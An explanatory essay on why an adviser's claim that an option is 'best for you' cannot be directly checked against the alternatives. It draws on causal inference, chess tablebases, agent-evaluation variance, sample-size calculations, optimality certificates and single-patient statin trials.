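# Why "do X, it is best for you" is hard to check against the alternatives

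## What "do X, it is best for you" claims

A personal recommendation is advice to one particular person about what to do, such as taking a job, having an operation or moving to a town. Doctors, careers counsellors, parents and financial planners give such advice, and institutions and AI systems can too. Often the adviser also claims that the action is best for the recipient. That claim ranks one action above everything else the recipient could do, and the recipient will do only one of these things. Statisticians have studied how to check such a ranking as causal inference, and decision theorists have studied it as choice under uncertainty. Philosophers have approached the problem through a long debate about what "ought" means when people do not know all the facts.

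An adviser might tell a 34-year-old office worker, "Retrain as a nurse, it is best for you." An alternative is any option the recipient could take instead of the recommended one, including doing nothing. This worker has two: staying in their present job or doing similar work for a different employer. "Retrain" is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false, but "it is best for you" is a claim that can be false. This best-for-you claim means that retraining is at least as good for the worker as every alternative.

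Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that advice carries a claim of this kind. In *Of Counsell*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, he noted that a commander and a counsellor can both say "Doe this", but the commander offers no reason beyond his own will, while the counsellor argues from the benefit to the person addressed. Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, uses the example of a parent whose teenager is going to a party to illustrate that the recipient of advice can therefore ask for reasons. "Be home by 10:30" is an order, and the teenager can only plead with the parent to change it. "Don't drink more than two beers" is advice, so the teenager may ask what would be so bad about a third, and a parent who has no answer must withdraw the advice. The same paper quotes John Searle, who wrote in 1969 that advising is "more like telling you what is best for you" than like requesting. Searle later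 changed his mind about the classification, and Habgood-Coote thinks that plenty of advising involves no recommendation (a friend may help just by asking good questions). But when an adviser does say "do X, it is best for you", the recipient is entitled to ask whether X really is best for them.

### The parts of the claim

In symbols, the adviser who recommends x claims that

U(x) ≥ U(a) for every available a,

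where U(a) stands for how good the recipient's life would be if they took option a. The sign is "at least as good as", so an adviser who recommends one of two equally good options has made no mistake.

The short formula hides several choices. A definition from statistics brings them out. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, considers a unit u (a person, say) who could receive either a treatment t or a control c, writes Y for the response that the researcher measures, and defines the effect as the difference

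Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u).

Holland calls this quantity the causal effect of t, relative to c, on u, as measured by Y. Each qualifier has a counterpart in the claim that X is best for you.

The phrase "relative to c" makes the claim comparative, because on Holland's account an effect is always relative to some other cause. "Retraining would do you good" is therefore incomplete until someone says what retraining is being compared with. "Best" is the most demanding case, since it compares retraining with every option on the list. An adviser who has compared retraining only with staying put has not yet supported the claim, even if retraining is clearly the better of the two. Holland also requires that the unit could have received either treatment, so by the same standard a job that the worker could not get does not belong on the list.

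"On u" makes it individual. The difference belongs to this worker, and I-know-someone-who evidence concerns a different u.

The phrase "as measured by Y" makes the claim evaluative, and Holland's statistical model doesn't determine which Y is right for a life. Someone has to pick a standard, such as income, health, satisfaction, or the achievement of the worker's own aims. Two standards can rank the same options differently, so an adviser who thinks mostly about meaningful work may sincerely call an option "best" when a recipient with debts would not. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, asks the parallel question about moral choice and distinguishes the values a person actually has, the values it would be reasonable for them to have, and the correct values, if there are any. Habgood-Coote argues that the natural starting point for advice is the recipient's own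 desires and goals, though an adviser may also try to persuade the recipient to adopt different ones. For the office worker, the standard will be life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, which is convenient but disputable.

The remaining choice is the date or period at which to measure the response, which must come after the treatment. Two years after the advice, the worker who retrained may still be a student on a low income, but after ten years, they may be an experienced nurse. The ranking of the options can change between those dates. Without a stated period, "best for you" is several claims at once, and an adviser can usually find one that came true. For the office worker, let U be average life satisfaction over the ten years after the choice.

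### Potential outcomes

A potential outcome is what would happen to a given person under a given option, whether or not the person takes it. *Problem of causal inference*, a section of the statistician Stef van Buuren's online textbook, gives the example of a patient called Joyce, who would live another four years with standard treatment and one year with a new surgery. If she gets the standard treatment, her doctors see that she lives four years. They never learn that she would have lived one year with the surgery, so they never learn that the choice gained her three years. At least half of the information needed to compute the effect on Joyce is missing. With three options, as in the office worker's case, two thirds is missing.

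Suppose, then, that someone could see all the worker's potential outcomes. The worker's satisfaction on the day of the advice is 6.0, and these are the averages for the ten years that follow:

| Option | Ten-year life satisfaction | Retraining minus this option |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain as a nurse | 7.1 | – |
| Stay in the present job | 6.4 | +0.7 |
| Change employer | 7.4 | −0.3 |

The worker follows the advice and ends up more than a point happier than before, which most people would thank the adviser for. The advice was still wrong, because changing employer would have made the worker even happier. The differences in the last column are individual effects, and the best-for-you claim holds only if none of them is negative.

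Now suppose that the numbers had been these instead:

| Option | Ten-year life satisfaction | Retraining minus this option |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain as a nurse | 5.0 | – |
| Stay in the present job | 4.2 | +0.8 |
| Change employer | 4.8 | +0.2 |

A worker follows advice to retrain, and the retraining goes badly. The decade would have been hard whatever the worker did, perhaps because of an illness or a divorce. The worker could understandably resent the adviser, but the advice was right because the alternatives would have been worse.

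In either world, the worker who retrains sees only the top row. Whether the claim was true depends on the counterfactual outcomes, which are the potential outcomes of the options not taken. A score of 7.1 is consistent with a wrong recommendation, but it is equally consistent with a correct one if changing employer would have led to 6.9.

### Best in fact, or best on the evidence

So far "best" has meant best given how each option would in fact have turned out. This is the after-the-fact reading, and an adviser may protest that nobody could be expected to meet it. On the before-the-fact reading the adviser claims only that x has the highest expected value:

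E[U(x) | I] ≥ E[U(a) | I] for every available a.

I is a body of information, and the expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given I. The outcomes in the first table show that the adviser was wrong, but the advice may still have been right given the information available beforehand, if the 7.4 depended on a wonderful manager whom nobody could have predicted.

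The two readings can disagree even when luck plays no role. Mason discusses a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson in which Jill, a physician, can give her patient drug A, B or C. Drug A will very probably relieve a skin complaint without fully curing it. One of B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She should surely prescribe A, even though she knows for certain that it is not in fact the best drug. If she tells the patient "take A, it is best for you", she gives excellent advice while knowing that her claim is false on the after-the-fact reading.

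Softening the after-the-fact reading to "most likely to be best" does not help, because it still ranks drug B, which has an even chance of being best, above drug A, which has none. The right choice also depends on how much better or worse the outcomes are. *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane 2010) gives the example of a driver at a blind country junction. Speeding through is very probably the best thing to do, since there is very probably no other car, but a driver would still be wrong to do it. If the hazard were only a mud puddle, the right choice would change, even though the odds and the ranking of the outcomes would stay the same.

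The before-the-fact reading must also specify whose information counts. Philosophers have debated this using a case in which ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, floodwater is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, compute the expected number of survivors as 5 for blocking A, 5 for blocking B and 9 for blocking neither. Then an adviser arrives who knows no better where the miners are but understands how the water will move. On the adviser's information, the expected number of survivors is 9 for blocking A and 5 for each of the other options. "Block A" is now the right advice, even though blocking A was not best on the recipient's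 information and is not best in fact.

So "best on the evidence" has to include what the adviser knows. If the careers adviser has heard that the worker's firm is about to close the office, that counts. Björnsson and Finlay suggest that a person making up their mind wants an answer based on something like the fullest information they can get before they have to act. Kolodny and MacFarlane doubt that any such formula can work, because an adviser with unexpected news will say "no, you're wrong" to a recipient who reasoned perfectly well, and the two seem really to disagree. This dispute about the meaning of "ought" need not be resolved here, since both sides accept that what is best on a given body of information can differ from what is best in fact. A checker needs the adviser to say which of these they meant, and on what information.

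An adviser's sincerity is not enough to support the claim on either reading. *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out Derek Parfit's distinction between acts that are wrong relative to the facts, to the available evidence, and to the agent's own beliefs. An adviser with absurd beliefs about nursing can be blameless relative to those beliefs while recommending something the evidence plainly counts against.

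Advisers seldom say which reading they mean, and it's easy to slide between them. "This is best for you" sounds like a promise about how things will go. When they go badly, the claim becomes "this was the best decision on what we knew". That may be true, but it is a different claim, and checking it means looking at the evidence and reasoning behind the decision rather than at what happened afterwards. Direct validation, which compares the outcomes of X and its alternatives for the same person, tests the after-the-fact reading.

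### Three claims that are easier to test

People often take evidence for a weaker statement as evidence that X was best.

Checking "X will turn out well" requires only the outcome of X and a baseline. If turning out well means ending above 6.0, the worker in the first table can confirm the claim and the worker in the second can refute it. Both would be misled if they took that result to settle whether X was best for them.

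"X is good enough" means that U(x) meets a threshold the recipient sets, say 6.5. Again, the outcome of X is enough to check the claim, which is part of the appeal of "good enough" as a decision rule.

"X works for most people" is a claim about a group, and researchers usually test it as a claim about the average effect, the mean of the individual effects over everyone in the group. They can estimate this without observing anyone under both options because, as Holland shows, the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, E(Yₜ) − E(Y꜀), and different people can supply the two averages. But the average doesn't show the effect on any one person. Retraining could beat changing employer by half a point on average and still leave our office worker 0.3 worse off. Statisticians have often been content with this. *Problem of causal inference* quotes Jerzy Neyman, who first defined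 individual effects in 1923, writing in 1935 that where average yields are identical, the question of effects on single plots seems "uninteresting and academic". That may be fair for plots of land, but the office worker asked about the effect on one person.

### The argument against direct validation

The difficulty can now take the form of an argument with five premises.

1. The best-for-you claim compares X with all the alternatives open to the recipient.
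2. Only the outcome of the chosen option is ever observed.
3. No later try repeats the first.
4. Other people's outcomes do not fix the recipient's own.
5. The recipient's later verdict is not a neutral measure of how the options compare.

Therefore nobody can directly validate the claim.

Premise 1 follows from the meaning of "best". Premise 2 is what Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. Together they leave the checker with a number for only one side of the inequality. The remaining premises rule out getting the other number by having the worker try the other job afterwards, looking at similar workers who took it, or asking the worker in ten years whether retraining was the right choice. These premises are less secure than the first two because they are partly empirical, and they may hold more firmly for a career than for a choice of breakfast. If one of them failed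 completely in some case, the missing number would be available there and the conclusion would not follow. A critic might also propose another method, such as using a model good enough to predict the worker's life at another employer. This would be an indirect check, because the number would be predicted rather than observed, and trusting it would mean trusting the model.

Evidence can still bear on a claim that "cannot be directly validated". Right after stating the fundamental problem, Holland says that being unable to observe both outcomes does not make relevant knowledge "completely absent". Results from other people, the adviser's record and the quality of the adviser's reasons can all make the claim more or less probable. The single observed outcome also carries some information. On a scale that stops at 10, an alternative had only 2.9 points of room to beat the worker's 7.1, but would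 have had 5 points of room to beat a 5.0. The happier worker's adviser is therefore somewhat more likely to have been right, unless whatever made those years good would have made them good in any job.

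## How the claim could be checked if every alternative could be tried

Suppose someone could wind the office worker's life back to the day of the advice as often as they liked. Checking "retrain as a nurse, it is best for you" would then take five steps:

1. List every option open to the worker on that day.
2. Restore the worker and the rest of the world to the state they were in on that day.
3. Have the worker take one option, and let that life run to the end of the ten years.
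4. Score it by the standard chosen beforehand, which here is average life satisfaction.
5. Go back to step 2 for the next option, and compare the scores once every option has had its run.

The claim is true if no option scores higher than retraining. This is direct validation in its pure form, since every row of the worker's table would come from an actual run. Step 2 matters most because the replayed worker differs from the original only in the choice, while two separate workers who choose differently also differ in talent, health and family.

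A household choosing an electricity tariff can come close to trying every alternative. With last year's meter readings, it can calculate what its bill for that year would have been under every tariff on the market and see which would have been cheapest. The calculation assumes that the household would have used the same amount of electricity at the same hours on any tariff. If it would have run the washing machine at midnight to get a cheap night rate, the answer may be wrong. Most choices change what happens next, so replaying the past with a different choice would have to let later events change in response.

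### Solved chess endgames

In chess, anyone can set up a position again and try a different move, because there are no dice or hidden cards. The rules also define every available move. A chess engine, a program that picks moves, tries out moves and replies internally and takes them back. In most positions it cannot follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of moves and estimates how good the resulting positions are. This cuts step 3 short, so the engine's "best move" is partly a forecast.

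Programmers have checked every alternative in chess positions with few pieces. An endgame tablebase is a database that holds the result of every position with a given set of pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides. A program builds it backwards, marking every checkmate, then every position where one move gives checkmate, then every position where all the defender's moves lead to a position it has already marked, and so on. Positions still unmarked at the end are draws. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the free chess site Lichess, reports that two programmers finished the tables for all 423,836,835,667,331 legal positions with seven pieces after five months of computing. A player can look up any of these positions to check whether a recommended move is best.

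Such a check can settle old arguments. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black had only one move that held the draw, a bishop move to the corner. According to Lichess' *Op1*, an announcement of newer tables, analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and the tables now confirm it instantly.

Even here, "best" depends on the standard used. Some tables measure how many moves remain until checkmate, and others how many remain until checkmate or a winning capture or promotion. The two measures can rank different moves first in the same won position. Their results also hold only if the player follows up perfectly, which matters if the advice is for a human. In one seven-piece position that revoof describes, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture. "This move wins" is true there but not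 much use to a club player, who might have better chances with a theoretically weaker move that sets a trap.

The procedure also grows quickly with the number of pieces. There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces, almost a hundred times as many as with seven. The tables that Lichess announced cover 1.3% of them and take up 63 tebibytes. Lichess says that full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon", and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces.

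### Resettable software and the problem of luck

Researchers can also reset software, though chance can still affect the result. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied coding agents, language models connected to programs that let them run tools and edit files. They gave each agent a working program that predicts flight delays and asked it to improve the predictions. Every run began in a new, isolated computing environment with the same files, instructions and computing budget, and nothing carried over between runs. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times and scored the resulting programs on a million flights that no agent had seen.

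Runs that started identically gave different results. The score was the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. In a further experiment, a larger model did better on average, but someone who ran each model once and chose the higher scorer would have wrongly picked the smaller one 28% of the time.

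The reset was incomplete, because the models ran on outside servers that the researchers could not hold constant. But even removing deliberate randomness doesn't make runs repeatable. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on a set of 500 software-repair tasks, including runs at "temperature 0", a setting that in theory makes a language model pick the same words every time. The scores still varied, partly because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers process requests in batches. Depending on the set-up, the best and worst of ten identical attempts at the whole set differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text and ended in quite different solutions. A human life surely contains at least as many small accidents that can grow into large differences.

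So the checker has to decide whether luck should stay the same in every replay. On the after-the-fact reading, it should. If the worker caught pneumonia in the third year for reasons unconnected with work, the worker should catch it again in every other run, and one run per option is then enough. On the before-the-fact reading, luck should vary from run to run among the possibilities that the available information left open, and the checker should average over many runs.

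Keeping luck the same across alternatives is hard because some luck occurs in only one of them. For example, a worker who changes employer never faces the questions on the nursing exam. Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, faced this problem with the records of 73 patients who had received therapy for depression. They built a model in which the theme of each session, the severity of the symptoms and a random term determine the severity at the next session. For each patient, they used the record to infer which values the random terms could have had, kept those values, and estimated what would have happened if the therapist had chosen up to three themes differently. For one patient, the average outcome improved by 9.5%. For most patients the gain was modest, which suggested that the therapists had chosen nearly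 as well as possible.

Several accounts of the luck involved can fit the same records and still imply different outcomes for the options not taken. Tsirtsis and colleagues had to assume one of these accounts, and they say the usefulness of their results depends on that assumption. They ran the replay inside their model, so it is an indirect check.

### What a full check would cost

Three options on the day of the advice seem to call for three runs. But the worker will choose again next year, and the score of the first choice depends on the later ones. If U(retrain) means how life would go given whatever the worker would in fact choose afterwards, three runs are still enough when the luck stays fixed. A careers adviser may mean something more ambitious, that retraining is the first step of the best plan available. That is how a chess tablebase treats a move. With three options a year for ten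 years, there are

3 × 3 × … × 3 = 3¹⁰ = 59,049

courses of life to compare. Running each from the beginning would take 590,490 years of simulated or relived time. A checker who could save the state at every fork would not have to repeat the shared early years, which brings the total down to 3 + 3² + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,572 years.

The work shrinks much more when different courses arrive at the same state, because whatever follows needs working out only once. This is what makes tablebases feasible. Tsirtsis and colleagues use the same technique, called dynamic programming. With 11 themes and 20 sessions, there are about 1.16 million ways to change at most three sessions, but their algorithm needs only roughly 16,500 steps. It can do this because the model assumes that the future depends on the patient's present severity and not on how the patient got there. A worker who returns to the old office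 after two unhappy years of nursing has debts, new friends and a different view of hospitals, and so is not in the same state as one who never left. If the state includes everything a person remembers, two courses of life practically never arrive at the same state.

Luck differs from run to run, so each option needs repeated runs, which multiplies the total again. Let σ be the standard deviation of an option's scores across repeated runs, and let δ be the true difference between two options' averages. If each option is run n times, the difference between the observed averages estimates δ with a standard error of σ√(2/n).

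The checker first needs a rule for declaring a difference. A two-sided test at the 5% level declares one when the observed gap is more than 1.960 standard errors from zero, so if the options are really equal, the checker raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The checker also wants an 80% chance (the "power" of the test) of noticing a real difference of size δ. For that, δ has to lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normally distributed quantity falls no more than 0.842 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. Hence

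δ = (1.960 + 0.842) × σ√(2/n),

and solving for n gives the formula that Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, recommend for clinical studies:

n = 2σ²(1.960 + 0.842)² / δ².

For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations (δ = 0.2σ), each option needs n = 2 × 7.85 / 0.04, or about 392 runs. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) round up to 393 in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*.

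Suppose the office worker's ten-year satisfaction has a standard deviation of one point across replays. A difference of 0.2 standard deviations is then 0.2 points, which was the margin by which retraining beat changing employer in the world where the decade went badly. Checking three options would take 1,176 ten-year replays, 392 for each option. Checking all 59,049 courses with the same number of replays each would take about 23 million.

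These numbers are still somewhat low. With 80% power, the checker misses a real difference of that size one time in five. The calculation also covers only one comparison, while checking "best" requires one for each rival. Naqvi and colleagues advise a stricter threshold when a study makes several comparisons. If the checker divides the 5% threshold equally between two rivals, the requirement rises from 392 to about 475 runs per option. Hickey and colleagues point out that halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, so detecting a gap of 0.1 standard deviations in a single comparison takes about 1,570 per option. No number of runs would expose every possible shortfall, however small. A recipient would probably not mind being a hundredth of a point short of the best, but the adviser's claim would still be false.

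Large differences take far fewer runs to detect. Using a rounded version of the same formula, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculate that about 21 runs of each model would have been enough to detect the larger model's advantage of 0.9 standard deviations. Detecting the difference between two agents on the same model would have taken between 39 and 113 runs of each agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three to five runs per task as common practice for environments with randomness. That may be enough for an average over hundreds of tasks, but on the single flight-delay task, comparisons based on three runs put the weaker of two pairings ahead between 28% and 44% of the time.

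### Why refuting is easier than confirming

If the claim is false, the checker may not need all these runs, because one better alternative refutes it. In the first of the worker's two worlds, a checker who started with "change employer" would see 7.4 against 7.1 and could stop. If they started with "stay in the present job", they would see 6.4 and have to continue. To confirm the claim, they must try every alternative on the list, and the list must be complete.

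If luck varies from run to run, refuting the claim also takes more than one run, because a single high score may be a fluke. But it still takes only one reliably better alternative to refute the claim, while confirming it requires checking every alternative.

Trying only some of the options still gives the claim some support. If there are a hundred options with no ties, and the checker tries ninety-nine picked at random, the chance that the untried one is the best is one in a hundred. But advisers don't leave out options at random. They are likely to omit unusual ones or those outside their own profession, and these may be very good or very bad for a particular person.

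In chess, leaving out a few options can lead to wrong answers. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and players nearly always choose the queen. Lichess describes an endgame with a rook and three pawns against a rook and one pawn. Solving it properly means first solving 175 other eight-piece endgames that can arise through promotion. A program that considered only queens would need just 8, but it would get some positions wrong, because now and then the knight or the rook is the right choice. The programmers knew what they were leaving out, but nobody has a complete list of the options open to a 34-year-old office worker. Perhaps the best one is to become a medical secretary at the hospital, or to move in with a sister in another town and work three days a week. If neither the worker nor the adviser thinks of it, it will not be tried.

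### Proving that nothing is better

Showing that no alternative could do better is enough to establish that an option is best. Sometimes a short argument can show this without anyone having to try every alternative.

The simplest such argument is dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every circumstance. If an employer offers the worker two contracts that are identical except that one pays more, the worker can rule out the lower-paying one without trying it. The argument can fail if the choice itself affects the circumstances, for example if the better-paid contract comes with a more demanding boss. Dominance can shorten a list of jobs, but it will rarely decide between nursing and office work, since each would turn out better in some possible futures.

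Another method is to find an upper bound, a value that no option can exceed. An option that reaches the bound must be best. A chess player who sees checkmate in one can ignore all other moves because nothing is better than winning. Chess engines also use bounds to rule out moves. If an engine finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it can reject the worse move without checking the other replies.

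For some problems there is a systematic way to find the bound. Take a freelancer who works up to four days a week. One client pays £300 a day but has at most three days of work, and another pays £200 a day and has plenty. Let x and y be the days spent on the first and second client. In hundreds of pounds, the freelancer wants to maximise

3x + 2y, where x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, and neither x nor y is negative.

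An adviser recommends three days for the first client and one for the second, which brings in 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11. Days can be split into hours and minutes, so there are infinitely many alternatives and no one could try them all. But the adviser can double the first limit to get 2x + 2y ≤ 8 and add the second, x ≤ 3. The sum is

3x + 2y ≤ 11.

Every permitted week satisfies both limits, so no permitted week brings in more than 11. The recommended week brings in 11, so it is best. The freelancer can check this proof in a minute without trusting the adviser or knowing how the adviser found the answer.

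The adviser has to find the multipliers 2 and 1, because other choices can give a looser bound. Tripling the first limit and ignoring the second, for example, gives a bound of 12, which is correct but does not prove that 11 is the maximum. In a similar case in lecture notes from Duke University, a first attempt shows that revenue cannot exceed 15, and a better combination of the limits lowers the bound to 13, which is attainable. Finding the lowest such bound is itself an optimisation problem, called the dual. For the freelancer, it means choosing non-negative multipliers u and v that make 4u + 3v as small as possible, subject to u + v ≥ 3 and u ≥ 2. These conditions ensure that the combined limits cover at least the £300 and £200 the clients pay. The solution is u = 2 and v = 1, which gives 11 again.

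The online text *Weak and Strong Duality* calls such a pair of matching solutions a "certificate of optimality". Every optimal solution to a linear problem of this kind has one. In *Certifying Algorithms*, the computer scientist Kurt Mehlhorn lists other problems where two solutions prove each other optimal, including finding the shortest path through a network, but he adds that there is no easy way to design such proofs.

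The freelancer's certificate depends on a known objective and known constraints. If the freelancer enjoys the second client's work enough to value a day of it at £350, the quantity to maximise becomes 3x + 3.5y. The best week is then four days for the second client, and the old proof is about the wrong quantity. If a third client would pay £400 a day, the proof also fails, because it covers only weeks made up of x and y. A certificate can cover infinitely many alternatives, but only ones that someone has described.

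For a career choice, nobody has a formula that turns shifts, wages and colleagues into the worker's satisfaction over ten years, even if satisfaction is the right thing to maximise. The constraints are also uncertain, because the worker does not know which employers would hire them, whether they would pass the nursing course, or how long their back would hold out on a hospital ward. An adviser could assume a formula and a set of constraints and prove that retraining is best under those assumptions, but the worker would then need a reason to believe the assumptions, as they would with a simulated life.

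## Why a life cannot be rewound and tried again

Without a formula for satisfaction, the office worker could try to get the missing numbers by living the alternatives one after another. The obstacle is the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe one unit's response to both treatments. Two of Holland's examples show that this problem is more obvious in some cases than in others.

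In one example, a fourth-grade pupil spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one and then sits a test. No one can ever see the score the pupil would have got on the other programme. If the pupil took the new programme first, repeating the year on the standard one would not reveal it, because the pupil would be older and would already know the arithmetic.

In another example, the unit is a room and the treatment is flicking the light switch. Someone who flicks the switch in a dark room and sees light has seen only one of the two outcomes, though they will feel that they have seen both. They have assumed that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. People would question that assumption only if the light had been going on and off by itself.

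Holland describes two ways around the problem. The "scientific" solution assumes that outcomes stay the same over time or between units, so an outcome seen at another time or on another unit can replace the missing one. For example, a scientist who knows a piece of laboratory equipment well may assume that it would give the same reading today as it did earlier. Careful work can make this assumption convincing but never certain. The "statistical" solution uses the average effect over many units instead, which Holland warns "may be irrelevant" to the unit that matters. A worker who wants to know about their own life therefore needs the scientific solution.

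### What a second try has to assume

Suppose the worker retrains as a nurse at 34 and averages 7.1 over the next ten years. At 44 they move to an office job with a new employer and average 6.9 until they are 54. Having tried both, they conclude that nursing was better by 0.2. But if changing employer at 34 would have brought an average of 7.4, this conclusion is wrong.

To see where the error comes from, suppose also that the worker would have averaged 7.0 from 44 to 54 if they had stayed in their old job until 44 and then changed employer, without ever nursing. The observed difference then splits into three parts:

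7.1 − 6.9 = (7.1 − 7.4) + (7.4 − 7.0) + (7.0 − 6.9)

0.2 = −0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1

The −0.3 is the individual effect the worker wanted to know, but the worker sees only the total of all three numbers. The 0.4 arises because changing employer at 44 is worse than changing at 34, and the 0.1 because ten years of nursing affected the years that followed.

Holland's assumption of *temporal stability*, that the response to an option does not depend on when the unit gets it, sets the 0.4 to zero. The assumption fails for the worker because at 44 they are older, the market for office staff has changed, and the employer with the wonderful manager may have closed. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* that even for one person, an effect can vary over time and with the method of measurement. They find that one way of averaging over this variation can give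 a positive effect and another a negative one.

Researchers can sometimes correct for a difference in dates. *TEA-Time* (2026) sets out conditions under which they can use an effect measured at one date to estimate the effect at another. In the simplest case, the passage of time multiplies the outcomes of all options by the same factor, and researchers can estimate that factor from any option they have observed at both dates. If people who stayed in their office jobs scored 5% lower in the second decade than in the first, an analyst could divide the worker's 6.9 by 0.95 to get about 7.3, which reverses the verdict. *TEA-Time* tests the method on more than 32,000 A/B tests (experiments that show different versions of web content to different visitors). It finds that the method is biased when the outcome depends on when the option started as well as when the outcome was measured, and in a career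 the starting date matters a great deal.

*Causal transience* is the assumption that the 0.1 is zero. It holds if neither the first option nor measuring its outcome changes the person enough to affect the later response. Ten years of nursing could raise or lower the later score. The worker may have a bad back and ten years less office experience, or may find any desk job restful after night shifts. A health insurer might hire them because they have been a nurse. And "stay in the present job" cannot be tried second, because by then someone else has the job.

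Shorter tries would leave less time for the worker to age and the market to change, but they wouldn't measure the effects of staying with an option. A worker who gave each option six months, for example, would spend the nursing trial in a classroom. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (2026) makes the general point that an intervention's effects may depend on how long it lasts, how long it takes to act and how long its effect persists.

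The remaining assumption, *unit homogeneity*, lets another person's outcome stand in for the missing one. Suppose a colleague of the same age and salary changes employer while the worker retrains. If the two would respond identically to each option, the colleague's score is the worker's missing number. Laboratory scientists prepare samples to look alike in every relevant respect, which Holland says makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it. Colleagues are not matched this closely, and with only 0.3 points between the options, even a small difference in temperament or luck over ten years could reverse the result.

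### A choice that can be repeated

The assumptions hold much better for some medicines. In a single-patient or "N-of-1" trial, one patient alternates between treatments, usually in random order. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports a set of these trials, called SAMSON, on statins, which lower cholesterol to prevent heart attacks and strokes. Many people stop taking statins because of side effects such as aching muscles. Yet large trials had found no more symptoms on statins than on placebo, a tablet with no active ingredient. Howard and colleagues remark that results from tens of thousands of other people do little to reassure a patient who feels ill.

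The researchers recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting them. Each was to receive twelve bottles, one a month. Four contained a statin (20 mg of atorvastatin a day), four contained identical-looking placebo tablets, and four were empty. A statistician put the bottles in random order. Neither the patients nor the trial staff knew which tablets were which, though patients could tell when a bottle was empty. Patients rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 on a phone app every day. If the symptoms became intolerable, they could stop that month's tablets and continue with the next bottle. To avoid making the tablets look too mild, the researchers replaced the scores after an early stop with estimates of how the patient would have felt if they had carried on.

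Forty-nine patients completed the year. The results were as follows:

| Type of month | Mean symptom score | 95% confidence interval | Months stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statin | 16.3 | 13.0 to 19.6 | 46 of 213 |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 12.1 to 18.7 | 38 of 221 |
| No tablet | 8.0 | 4.7 to 11.3 | – |

Patients' symptom scores were 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in months on placebo and 16.3 in months on statins. Howard and colleagues divide the increase on placebo by the increase on statins and report a ratio of 0.90, so about nine tenths of the extra symptoms on statins came from taking a tablet at all. This is a nocebo effect, in which expecting harm produces real symptoms.

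The patients discussed their own results with a doctor and a nurse. Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 were taking statins again, including 10 who had stopped tablets early during the trial because of side effects. Another 4 planned to restart. Of the 25 who had decided against restarting, 18 gave side effects as the reason. There was no comparison group outside the trial, so it's unclear how many would have restarted anyway, though none of the patients intended to when they joined.

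A second try could stand in for the first here because of the timing of statin symptoms and the choice of patients. The researchers admitted only people whose symptoms had started within two weeks of starting a statin, so a month was long enough for symptoms to appear. Symptoms also faded quickly, with scores falling by more than half within three days on 55% of the occasions when patients stopped tablets. If statins had caused lasting symptoms, patients should also have felt bad in the months with empty bottles, but they felt much better then than in the placebo months. There were four months of each kind, scattered over the year, so a cold in February or a slow decline in health was unlikely to affect only one kind.

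The schedule also prevented a mistake patients make when they experiment on their own. They tend to stop a drug when they feel worst and restart it when they feel well. Symptoms come and go anyway, so stopping seems to cure them and restarting seems to bring them back. Howard and colleagues describe two patients who had presumably blamed statins for symptoms with another cause. One had intense symptoms all year with or without tablets. The other had previously found statins intolerable but had almost no symptoms in any month.

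*Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* (2021) reports a larger series, StatinWISE, in which 200 people went through six two-month periods of statin or placebo. Symptoms averaged 0.11 points lower on the statin than on placebo on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference small enough to be chance. Two thirds of those who finished said they had resumed long-term treatment. According to *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, which compares the two projects, StatinWISE analysed symptoms only from the last seven days of a month, while SAMSON used the whole month. This delay gives any effects of the previous tablets time to wear off. But StatinWISE had no tablet-free periods, so it could not separate nocebo symptoms from aches that patients would have had anyway.

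Even under these good conditions, the evidence about any one patient was limited. SAMSON's researchers had planned to calculate the ratio for each patient. But some patients had fewer symptoms on statins than with no tablets, which made the denominator negative, and others had almost the same, which made the ratio enormous. The individual ratios gave an overall figure of 2.2 with a confidence interval from −62.3 to 66.7, so an independent statistician advised pooling the patients first, which makes the 0.90 a group result. A patient could still compare their own monthly scores, but by the formula that Hickey and colleagues recommend, a difference would have to be about two standard deviations of that patient's month-to-month variation for four months of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

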